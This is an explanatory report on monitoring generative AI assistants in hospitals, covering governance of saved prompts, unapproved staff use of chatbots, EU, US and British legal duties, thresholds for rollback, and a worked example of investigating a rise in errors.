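| Individual | 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every output |
| Trial | About 1–5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patient cases |
| Limited launch | About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, including a check of safety; teaching material; results sent to the central team |
| Duke Approved | Everyone eligible for that use | Governance approval, with continuing automated fact-checking, consistency checks and audits by a language model |

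By the end of the study, users had run 752 SmartTasks 15,322 times, and two SmartTasks had completed health-system approval. Each SmartTask has an identifier, and Duke logs every run with its answer and citations, so staff can find the people who used a SmartTask if it is faulty.

Yeh and colleagues describe these thresholds as pragmatic, and nobody has independently validated them. The trial stage is an especially weak statistical test. With five cases, a success rate above 85% requires all five to succeed, and a task that works only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. Passing this test may be enough for a handful of users who still check every output, but it isn't good evidence that the task is reliable.

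The scheme also covers only saved prompts, which accounted for 19.0% of tasks. In a larger share, 26.5%, users ran an identical prompt on more than one patient without saving it as a SmartTask. Duke could find these unsaved prompts in its logs and invite the users who wrote them to submit them.

Yeh and colleagues argue for letting anyone write tasks, as long as Duke logs them. They report that restrictions moved the work into personal documents that nobody oversaw. This is a strong argument, but the scheme's stages mostly test whether a task works well, so a prompt that recommends treatment could pass every accuracy test and still fall outside Scout's scope. A hospital that copies the scheme should check each saved task against its scope conditions before testing it.

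### Unapproved tools

The best-documented case of unapproved use comes from child protection in the Australian state of Victoria. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes how a worker used ChatGPT to draft a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The court report stated that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, then cited the same doll as evidence that the parents provided "age-appropriate toys". A manager approved the report. About a week after it was submitted, a department lawyer noticed its odd language and weak risk assessment.

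The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors didn't change any decision about the child, but they could have. The case still caused harm. OVIC found that the worker had probably entered names and other personal details into ChatGPT, disclosing them to an outside company. When the parents and carer learned of this, they described feeling anxious or overwhelmed.

The department then tried to find out how common such use was. Its logs showed that nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees had visited the ChatGPT website on work devices between July and December 2023, but not what they had typed. It emailed these employees to ask for examples of safe and constructive use, and ten replied. Senior staff also reviewed 796 cases from the worker's unit and found signs of ChatGPT use, such as American spelling and excessively positive descriptions, in 100 of them. They sometimes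 disagreed about whether the cause was ChatGPT or poor practice. Colleagues had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months, so a safe way to raise concerns might have revealed it sooner than checking logs would have.

Harm can also come from a tool that nobody meant to use. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an AI note-taker that joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. It got in through the personal calendar of a doctor who had left the hospital 15 months earlier but was still on the invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there.

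ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* warns that clinicians, other staff and patients increasingly use general chatbots that nobody has validated for health care. In an ECRI test, one chatbot wrongly said that staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which could burn the patient. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately tested general chatbots rather than those designed for health care. The warning therefore applies more directly to a doctor who opens ChatGPT on a phone than to one who uses an approved record assistant.

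Surveys suggest that unapproved tools are widespread, but they don't show how often people use them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, reports that 70% of 151 health care leaders had found a tool built with AI that handled patient data without the IT department's knowledge. The figure in TechTarget's headline, *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), seems to come from a survey of 250 leaders by the software company Imprivata. Brinsa describes the result more carefully, writing that 72% of the leaders reported that AI was deployed without IT approval at least occasionally.

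Staff often have understandable reasons for using unauthorised tools. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson and Holmén (2026) analysed written comments from a survey of 357 doctors. Those who used unauthorised tools wanted second opinions on rare cases, help with paperwork and patient communication, and easier access to research. They said they were making up for gaps in their employers' systems. The survey took place between December 2023 and January 2024, so doctors who now have an approved tool may behave differently. But Rao and colleagues point out that staff with an authorised tool may still use personal accounts for some questions.

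A hospital can look for unapproved tools in its network logs, software lists and meeting records, and remove former staff from recurring invitations. These steps will not detect a doctor who uses an unapproved tool on a personal phone over a mobile connection. Anonymous surveys can help estimate this use if staff trust that their answers are anonymous.

### Block, warn, retrain or approve

Blocking suits cases where the rules are clear and the stakes are high. OVIC ordered the department to block 15 named AI tools for child protection staff until November 2026 and to scan regularly for new ones. The regulator considered the risks too great for guidance alone, which seems reasonable given what the department knew about its staff's use. Petersson and Holmén argue against relying only on prohibition, because it doesn't meet the need that led staff to use the tools. A hospital can block public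 chatbots on its own network and also offer staff a better tool.

Boston Children's Hospital similarly gave staff an internal chatbot as an approved alternative to public ones. Arnett reports in the trade magazine *24×7* that the hospital also defined permitted uses and supplied about 450 prompts for staff to adapt. Stanford Medicine Children's Health made its chatbot available mainly to nonclinical staff, so that people could gain experience with administrative work before anyone considered using it to direct care. It's unclear how much either approach reduced the use of public tools.

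Warnings suit requests that software can't classify with confidence. But if the hospital showed one for each of the classifier's 576 flags, 69% would be wrong, and staff would soon learn to dismiss them. It could instead show warnings only for flags above a stricter threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. If flags fall after the warnings begin, use outside the approved scope may have fallen, or doctors may have learned to rephrase their requests. The random audit can help to show which happened.

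Training helps when people don't know the rules. The Victorian department already had general policies and courses on privacy and security, but OVIC found that staff couldn't be expected to work out from these how to use ChatGPT. The hospital's training should therefore include real requests, especially borderline ones, with the ruling on each.

If many staff keep asking for the same out-of-scope task, the hospital should consider approving it. Suppose 70 of the 200 out-of-scope requests each month concern 16- and 17-year-olds on adult wards. Without the assistant, these patients' doctors have to search the records by hand. The hospital could test the assistant on 300 past cases before allowing live use. If auditors found no serious unsupported claims in those cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Auditors would also need to check for omissions that matter more in younger patients,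 such as a missing weight when a drug dose depends on it.

An extension of the approved scope needs its own baseline, training and entry in the approval, and it may change the tool's legal status. Until the hospital approves the extension, the access rule should stay in place, and doctors should have a quick way to reach a person who can help.

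## Who is legally required to monitor and report

So far, the hospital has monitored its assistant by choice. Whether the law requires any of this depends on where the hospital is, who built the tool and what the tool is for. Several of the texts that people cite as monitoring rules don't apply yet or were never binding. NIST's AI 800-4 report, for example, describes difficulties and imposes no duties. In December 2026, the main texts stand as follows:

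| Text | Status | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 25 and 26 | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Law, formally applicable since August 2026, probably with no practical effect yet | Suppliers of high-risk systems |
| US medical device reporting rules | Law in force | Device makers and hospitals |
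| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Request for comments | Nobody is bound |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | Binding instruction | US federal agencies |
| US bank model-risk guidance | Guidance that leaves out generative AI | Banks |
| Device surveillance regulations in Great Britain | Law in force | Device manufacturers |

### The EU's monitoring duties and their dates

The monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. Annex I lists product safety laws, including those for medical devices. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The hospital's assistant only finds and summarises information, so it probably belongs to neither group. If it recommended treatments,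 it would probably be a medical device that needs such an assessment.

The Act's "provider" is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Under Springlex's *Article 72* (2024), providers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of these data may come from deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions, give oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents.

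Under the wording that the software consultancy INNOQ reproduces, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use when monitoring a system. If the provider asks only for reports of crashes, a hospital could arguably comply without auditing any answers. The rule on logs is firmer, and if the automatic log includes the retrieved text, deleting that text after 90 days would be too early.

None of the deployer's duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 25 and 26. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

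The effect of the postponement on Articles 72 and 73 is less clear, because the amendments did not postpone the chapter that contains them. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives their start date as 2 August 2026, which is formally right. But both articles concern only high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone the rules that define "high-risk". Providers therefore probably have nothing to report under these articles before December 2027, though this is an inference from how the articles fit together, not an official ruling.

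Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because the high-risk duties apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Language-model tools change often, so whether the duties apply will often depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, some suppliers will have a reason to delay updates.

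The amendments also replaced the binding template that the Commission was to adopt for providers' monitoring plans with a voluntary one. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish it with guidance. Providers can then fit the plan to their own organisation, but two providers may measure such different things that a hospital can't compare their tools.

### Changing what a tool is for

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that bought an assistant for summaries and then approved it for treatment advice could take on the provider's duties, including the monitoring plan and incident reports.

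The hospital would then need information that only the original supplier has. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the supplier to provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the supplier does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in the terms of sale may be enough. The hospital should therefore look for such a sentence before it extends the approved scope, because it could take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the supplier's help.

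A hospital that builds its own assistant, as Stanford and Duke did, would be both provider and deployer under these definitions. If the system is high-risk, Article 25 requires the hospital and the company that supplies the language model to agree in writing on the information and access the hospital will get.

### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

A serious incident is a fault that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a likely link between the incident and its system. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and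 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a high-risk system that sorts emergency calls gives a heart attack low priority, and the caller dies. If the ambulance service learns of the incident on 3 March, it must tell the provider immediately, and the provider must report it by 13 March, though the first report may be incomplete. If the service can't reach the provider, it must report the incident itself, according to the copy of the deployer rules in *Article 26*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

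The provider must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it can't alter the system in a way that might obscure the cause. A provider that wants to correct a fault within hours should keep an exact copy of the faulty version.

For medical devices, reports under the AI Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own procedure for deaths and injuries.

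These duties depend on harm, not error rates. Even if the hospital's bad answers increased from 520 to 1,040 a month, they would lead to an incident report only if a patient was seriously harmed and somebody connected the harm with the assistant. *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, by the law firm Hunton, notes that the Commission's draft guidance gives significant drops in accuracy as an example of an incident or malfunction, but the drop would still have to lead to one of the listed harms. The Act required final guidance by August 2025, and the Commission was still consulting on its draft that November.

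Article 26 also requires deployers who have reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, to tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This duty may matter more for monitoring, because a sharp rise in serious errors could trigger it before anyone is hurt.

### US device law and the tools outside it

US law already requires some reports about medical devices. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A hospital has ten working days to notify both the FDA and the manufacturer of a death that a device may have caused, and to notify the manufacturer of a serious injury.

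Much hospital software is not a device, so these rules don't cover it. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes administrative software and some software that stores or displays patient records. It also excludes some decision support software for health professionals, if they can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. This last exclusion doesn't apply to a chatbot that advises patients.

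There is a good case that the hospital's assistant falls outside the definition of a medical device, because it reports what the record contains and shows its sources. But the exclusion for patient records doesn't cover software that analyses them for diagnosis or treatment, and selecting what matters for a summary is closer to analysis than a plain search is. If the assistant isn't a device, the hospital has no duty to report its errors to the FDA.

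### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA states on the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for companies. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

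The paper would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The fullest summary is Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from a law firm. It lists three possible kinds of monitoring, which closely resemble what the hospital already does:

| FDA idea | Hospital's equivalent |
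|---|---|
| Repeating benchmark tests periodically | Reference set |
| Having clinicians review a sample of outputs | Monthly audit of 500 answers |
| Watching for worse performance or drift | Control charts |

The FDA also asks how device makers should detect changes in language models they buy from other companies. According to another law firm's summary, Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the maker's own.

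The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Suppose a developer tests 100 answers and finds 3 bad ones. The true error rate could plausibly be between 1.0% and 8.5%. Auditing 500 answers in the first month would narrow this range considerably. But if the rate were 8.5% and the tool gave 20,000 answers that month, 1,700 would be bad, about 1,180 more than at the hospital's baseline rate. If the developer first released the tool to a few departments and it gave only 1,000 answers, 85 would be bad at the same rate.

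The exchange can therefore be reasonable if the first release is small and someone is required to act on the results. It also provides evidence from real use, which earlier testing can't. The danger is that the device will be released without being monitored. In the review that Dolin and colleagues cited, few AI health tools had a surveillance plan.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will go through with the exchange. Earlier FDA guidance allowed post-release data to settle some questions about a device, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, while the pre-release testing ideas seem to fit existing procedures.

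### Federal agencies, banks and Great Britain

Memo M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards, train the people who operate them and provide human oversight. Monitoring includes periodic human review where feasible and should detect changes in the system and in how people use it. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. They must stop using a system that doesn't meet the requirements unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

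The memo binds agencies but not the companies that sell to them. It would cover a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, but the department could decide that a record summary isn't a principal basis for a doctor's decision. The monitoring requirement would then not apply to the assistant because a clinician reviews its output, even if the clinician reviews it poorly.

From 2011, US banks followed model risk guidance that called for them to monitor their models continuously and compare predictions with outcomes. In April 2026, regulators replaced it with guidance that excludes generative AI. They still expect banks to control its risks, but banks have to decide for themselves what to measure. EU banks will also have some freedom, because the AI Act treats a financial institution as meeting the deployer's monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in financial services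 law.

In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers of medical devices to run a surveillance system under a written plan. Manufacturers must generally report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator within 15 days, but the limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. These regulations don't require hospitals to audit what a device produces.

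Whether surveillance rules apply also depends on how a country defines a medical device. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats software that uses generative AI to summarise consultations as likely to be a medical device, so the same scribe could be subject to surveillance rules in England but not in the United States.

### Should developers or hospitals be responsible?

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Who should be responsible for monitoring was one of the main disputes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want responsibility for safety and performance to fall on technology companies, which they say are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

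Anthropic's server fault supports this argument. The hospital's audits would probably have missed its early stage and couldn't have revealed its cause. Only the supplier can inspect the model and its servers, and one correction helps every customer. A small clinic also can't afford 500 audits a month.

The developers' best argument is that they can't see how people use the tool. A developer doesn't know that a hospital's radiology feed has stopped, that a ward sends summaries to patients, or that clinicians approve them without reading them. To find out, it would need access to patient records and staff activity, which many hospitals would rightly refuse. It also seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for a use it expressly ruled out.

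The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business federation whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device, and to avoid sharp cutoffs where a small difference between products brings a much heavier burden. It also wants risk assessments to consider whether a person reviews the output before it affects the patient, and how qualified that person is.

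This last request is reasonable because a good reviewer prevents harm, but the amount of harm prevented depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. A developer that gets credit for human review should therefore have to show that the review works, which requires the hospital's data.

Neither developers nor hospitals can do all the monitoring, so each should be responsible for what it can observe. Developers should rerun their tests after every change, tell customers about changes and known faults, and look for patterns in complaints from many sites. Hospitals should compare answers with patient records, check performance across subgroups, check for use outside the approved scope, and measure human review of the answers. Small clinics could share the work. If 50 clinics each graded ten random answers a month, which would take each of them under two hours, the developer could pool the grades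 into a monthly sample of 500. The sample could reveal a bad model update, but each clinic would learn almost nothing from it about faults in its own records or index.

The FDA is also considering a voluntary file through which model companies would give it confidential information to use when reviewing devices. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would remain responsible for showing that their products are safe and effective. The file would help the FDA, but hospitals still couldn't inspect the model. For now, a hospital has to get what it needs through its contract, such as advance notice of model changes and a request number for every answer.

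### Which signals the law requires

The regimes ask for little of what the hospital measures:

| Regime | Results by subgroup | Data on use | Data on reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider states performance for specific groups where appropriate | Logs for six months, but no required rate of out-of-scope use | Competent overseers, but no measure of the errors they catch |
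| US device reporting | None | Only user errors that may have contributed to a reportable event | None |
| OMB M-25-21 | Agencies look for harmful effects, including possible civil rights violations, but choose the groups | Agencies watch for changes in the context of use | Training and oversight, but no measure of errors caught |
| Device surveillance in Great Britain | Largely left to the manufacturer's plan | Largely left to the manufacturer's plan | Largely left to the manufacturer's plan |

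The largest gap is that the EU and OMB rules rely on human oversight but don't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A hospital could meet the requirement by training its clinicians and recording that they approved every summary, even if they missed most of the mistakes.

Monitoring performance by subgroup is also mostly voluntary, but the 2026 amendments removed one obstacle in the EU. A new Article 4a allows deployers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, though it expressly doesn't require them to. The hospital would first have to show that other data, including artificial data, weren't enough. It would have to delete the sensitive data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, and it couldn't pass the data to anyone else. To tell the supplier that the assistant made twice as many errors for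 one ethnic group, the hospital would have to do the comparison itself and send only totals that identify nobody.

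## Turning a warning into a decision

A warning helps patients only if someone acts on it. When a measure crosses its limit, people will disagree about what to do. Engineers may want another month of data, while ward staff may want to keep a tool that saves them time. The hospital can avoid much of this argument by deciding before launch which results will lead to which actions.

### Setting thresholds before launch

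*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing a monitoring plan before deployment, with the baseline, alert thresholds, review frequency, responsible people, escalation routes and criteria for rollback or retirement. The plan also has to define each measure exactly. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* excludes statements the auditor couldn't decide on from the rate of unsupported statements and reports them separately. If the hospital's auditors couldn't decide on 40 of their 500 answers, the 13 unsupported answers would give a rate of 2.8% (13 of 460) instead of 2.6% (13 of 500).

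A control limit shows when chance is an unlikely explanation for a change, but not whether the change justifies action. That depends on what the action costs and how much harm it would prevent:

act if p > cost of acting / harm prevented if the problem is real

Suppose the hospital suspects that the assistant's error rate has doubled. If it has, the assistant would give about 121 extra bad answers in a week, and reviewers who catch 60% of errors would miss 49 of them. If the hospital counts each missed error as equal to ten hours of staff time, waiting a week would be as bad as losing 490 hours. Going back to the previous version might take 20 hours, so it would be worth doing if the chance that the error rate has doubled is above 4%.

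Switching the assistant off takes up much more of clinicians' time. If it saves them five minutes per answer, a week without it adds about 389 hours of work, so the hospital should be about 79% sure of the problem before switching it off. This assumes that clinicians who search the record by hand make mistakes about as often as the assistant did at baseline.

These thresholds depend heavily on how severe the errors are. If the hospital counted each missed error as 100 hours, it should switch the assistant off at a probability of only 8%. The thresholds also depend on how many answers the tool gives. At 200 answers a month, a doubled error rate would lead to one missed error every two weeks. If each missed error counted as ten hours, it would take about a month of avoided errors to offset a 20-hour rollback.

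False alarms waste staff time and lead people to ignore warnings, so the hospital should use low thresholds for minor, reversible actions and higher ones for major actions. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that software respond automatically when the rate of unsupported claims exceeds a threshold, for example by refusing requests or rolling back. Automatic rollback could suit the hospital, but with automatic shutdown, a faulty checker could disable a working tool.

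### When one case is enough

If the assistant puts another patient's blood test into a summary, the hospital should act at once, because working access controls should almost never allow this. A single case in 20,000 answers would have no visible effect on the error rate, and the random audit would have only a 2.5% chance of including it.

A rough calculation shows that even one confirmed case can be strong evidence of a fault. Suppose such a mix-up happens once in ten million answers when the controls work and once in ten thousand when they're broken. In a month with 20,000 answers, the chance of at least one case is 0.2% with working controls and 86% with broken ones. Even if the hospital had thought a fault only 1% likely, a confirmed case would raise that probability to about 81%.

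Hyperscribe, a tool from the software company Canvas Medical, turns recorded consultations into chart updates. Shah and colleagues at Canvas list a user-reported case of "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating advanced AI, would also escalate findings by severity rather than number. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* suggests pausing a tool after one serious error that staff can attribute to it, or when its error rate exceeds a set threshold. But a hospital that accepted about 520 serious unsupported claims a month when it approved the tool can't pause it after every serious error, and another wrong dose of a familiar kind adds little information.

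The hospital should list in advance the events that justify immediate action. These could include data from the wrong patient, an answer sent directly to a patient, and any error that may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Without a list, the response is likely to depend on how upsetting the case is and who hears about it.

### Who does what after a warning

Each step needs one owner, even if several people do the work:

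| Step | Owner | The step is complete when |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the warning | Audit lead | Auditors have checked whether the errors are real |
| Contain the problem | Clinical safety officer on duty | The officer has restricted the tool, rolled it back, switched it off, or recorded why not |
| Find affected outputs | Records analyst | The hospital has a list of answers, users and patients |
| Assign the cause | Technical lead | Staff can reproduce the fault or have marked the cause as undetermined |
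| Correct the fault | Technical lead, with the supplier | A corrected version exists under its own version number |
| Retest | Audit lead | The new version passes tests that include this fault |
| Approve again | Chair of the AI committee | The chair has signed an approval for that version |
| Tell those affected | Patient safety manager | Clinicians, patients, the supplier and any regulator that must know have the facts |

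The safety officer needs authority to switch the tool off at night without waiting for a committee. The audit lead runs the retest because engineers may be too quick to believe their own fix worked. Notification should begin as soon as the warning is confirmed, even though it comes last in the table, because a clinician may be about to use a wrong dose.

Containment also takes preparation. The hospital can only roll back if the supplier still offers the old model. *Memory in Large Language Models* recommends keeping separate versions of the model and the retrieval index, and recording which versions belong together. Otherwise, the hospital might pair the old model with an index or instructions it never tested together. *From model failure to system harm* also calls for downtime procedures. Clinicians who have relied on the assistant for a year may be slow at searching records by hand, so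 the hospital should occasionally have them practise.

### Flags rise from 5% to 6%

Suppose the supplier replaces the assistant's model on the first of the month. That month, the checker flags 1,200 of 20,000 answers, up from 1,000 the month before. The rise is too large to blame on chance. If the checker is as accurate as before, the true error rate has risen from 2.6% to 3.9%. The random audit finds 17 bad answers in 500, which fits either rate.

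The timing makes the new model an obvious suspect, but four other causes could produce the same rise:

| Cause | Readings that point to it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Auditors find that most of the extra flags are false alarms, and reference results are steady | Leave the assistant on and stop using the flag rate until the checker is recalibrated |
| Sources | Planted questions fail, or one type of document has stopped reaching the index; answers are fine when software supplies the right passages | Block questions that need the missing documents, repair the feed and look for affected answers |
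| Model | Reference results get worse even when software supplies the right passages, and the old version still does well | Roll back to the old version |
| New user group | Errors rise only among people who recently gained access | Suspend that group's access, then retrain its members or adapt the tool |
| New tasks | Each type of request has its usual error rate, but risky types have become more common | Restrict those types until the hospital has tested and approved them |

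New tasks could easily explain the whole rise. In the earlier example, the growth in dose calculations alone would bring the flag rate to 5.9%, and rolling back the model would not lower it.

Rerunning the checker on old graded answers can't rule out the checker as the cause of a rise in flags, because it may raise more false alarms only on the new model's answers. Auditors therefore have to read some of the newly flagged answers.

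The auditors read 100 of the 1,200, chosen at random, which takes about 17 hours. About 35 of the 100 should be real errors if the checker's specificity has fallen to 0.96, and about 52 if the error rate has risen to 3.9%. A sample of this size will point to the wrong explanation about one time in 20. They find 51 real errors, so the assistant is probably giving more bad answers.

The mix of users and requests is unchanged, and the system still passes the planted questions. On the 200 reference questions, 12 answers have changed from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. Most of the 12 are still wrong even when software gives the model the right passages. The safety officer rolls back to the old version that day and keeps an exact copy of the new one for the investigation.

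The hospital now has to go back through a month of answers. At an error rate of 3.9%, about 779 contained errors. If reviewers caught 60% of these, they missed about 312, which is 104 more than usual. The auditors notice that many of the new errors involve doses that changed during a patient's stay. Software can therefore compare every dose in the month's answers with the medication list for that day and also find errors that the checker missed. Staff begin with patients who are still in hospital and with summaries that clinicians saved to the chart.

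The technical lead finds that the new model tends to report the first dose it reads, and instructs the model to copy the latest dose and its date word for word. The audit lead then reruns the reference set with 20 added questions about changed doses. Next, the corrected version answers live requests in the background while clinicians see only the old version's answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends such shadow runs for high-risk uses, and limited rollouts with stopping rules set in advance.

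The hospital gives the new version to two wards, audits 200 answers and stops the rollout if 10 or more are bad. This rule would wrongly stop a version with the baseline error rate about 4% of the time, but would stop one with double that rate only about 60% of the time, so passing is encouraging but far from conclusive. The committee chair then approves the new version, and the monthly audits start to build a new baseline for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly recommends that every model update have validation criteria set in advance, a documented approval and a way to roll back.

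If the investigation had found no cause, the hospital should have stayed on the old version. If the supplier had already withdrawn that version, the officer could have blocked questions about doses and left the rest of the assistant running.

### What Hyperscribe's developers measured

Shah and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of this cycle in a working product, Hyperscribe. Its users left 107 feedback entries over about three months between September and December 2025. The share that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share with positive comments rose from 14% to 45%.

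Some entries led to specific repairs. One clinician reported that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the tool recorded them as hers. The team traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and changed the speech recognition supplier. Such complaints then dropped to two.

The overall shift in feedback is weak evidence that errors became less common. For example, the percentages would fit 11 error reports among 14 entries in September and 12 among 40 in December. The number of error reports would then have risen slightly, even though their share fell by more than half. Even a fall in the number would be hard to interpret without knowing how many notes Hyperscribe wrote. Users may also have stopped reporting faults they had already reported, or stopped using the tool for tasks it did badly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback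 came from early adopters and may overrepresent the most engaged users.

The tests before release are stronger evidence. Each of seven versions generated ten notes for each of 823 cases, and a language model scored the notes against criteria written by clinicians and another model. The median score was 83% to 84% for the first four versions and about 95% for the last three. It rose when Canvas switched to newer language models. Changes to prompts and output structure had made almost no difference to the median, although users noticed some of the fixes.

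Testing cost about $3,600 per version, or 44 cents per note. The larger burden was the 919 hours clinicians spent writing and checking the scoring criteria, rather than reading feedback. The hospital in the worked example spends roughly as many hours on 11 months of audits, but Canvas can reuse the criteria for later versions. Canvas funded the work, and its staff built the tool and analysed the results, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the study.

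### How many organisations monitor their tools

A commonly cited figure is that 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI in 2024. It comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a national survey by the American Hospital Association. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) repeats it in roughly this form.

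The original figure is narrower because it covers only hospitals that already used machine learning or other predictive models in their record systems, about three-quarters of all hospitals. As a share of all hospitals, it would be about 44%. It also probably excludes hospitals that monitored only a few of their models. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive AI they had evaluated, and the researchers counted those that had evaluated most or all of it.

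The answers came from hospital managers, who may have overstated what they did, and 44.7% of hospitals didn't complete the survey. "Monitoring" could mean anything from monthly audits to a single review after launch. Most importantly, the question was about predictive models, so the figure doesn't directly measure monitoring of language-model tools.

Those tools have since spread quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals, and 26% used AI to summarise charts when patients moved between care settings. The study measured adoption but not monitoring, so there still seems to be no national figure for how many hospitals monitor generative AI.

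US federal agencies publish more about individual tools. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses that agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk controls. When that information is missing, outsiders can't check whether anyone monitored the tool.

The April 2026 deadline for these controls forced some decisions. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 deployed uses and retired or pulled back four others. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its inventory listed the monitoring procedures as unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from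 the requirements.

Evidence from private companies is weaker. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, 48% of organisations monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, and 54% had a written plan for responding to incidents. Only 9% of small companies monitored their systems. Only 30% of organisations had put generative AI into regular use, so many of the answers may concern other kinds of AI.

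### Does monitoring reduce harm?

There is very little direct evidence on how well monitoring systems and the responses to their warnings work. El Arab and colleagues found that studies testing them were "largely absent". Their review did include teams that used monitoring to correct or replace faulty models, mostly in radiology. These cases show that monitoring can lead to repairs, but not that the repairs helped patients. The review's studies of language models all concerned safety before deployment. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* likewise acknowledges that the evidence it examined included no tests of whether its proposed measures, including suspension rules, reduce harm.

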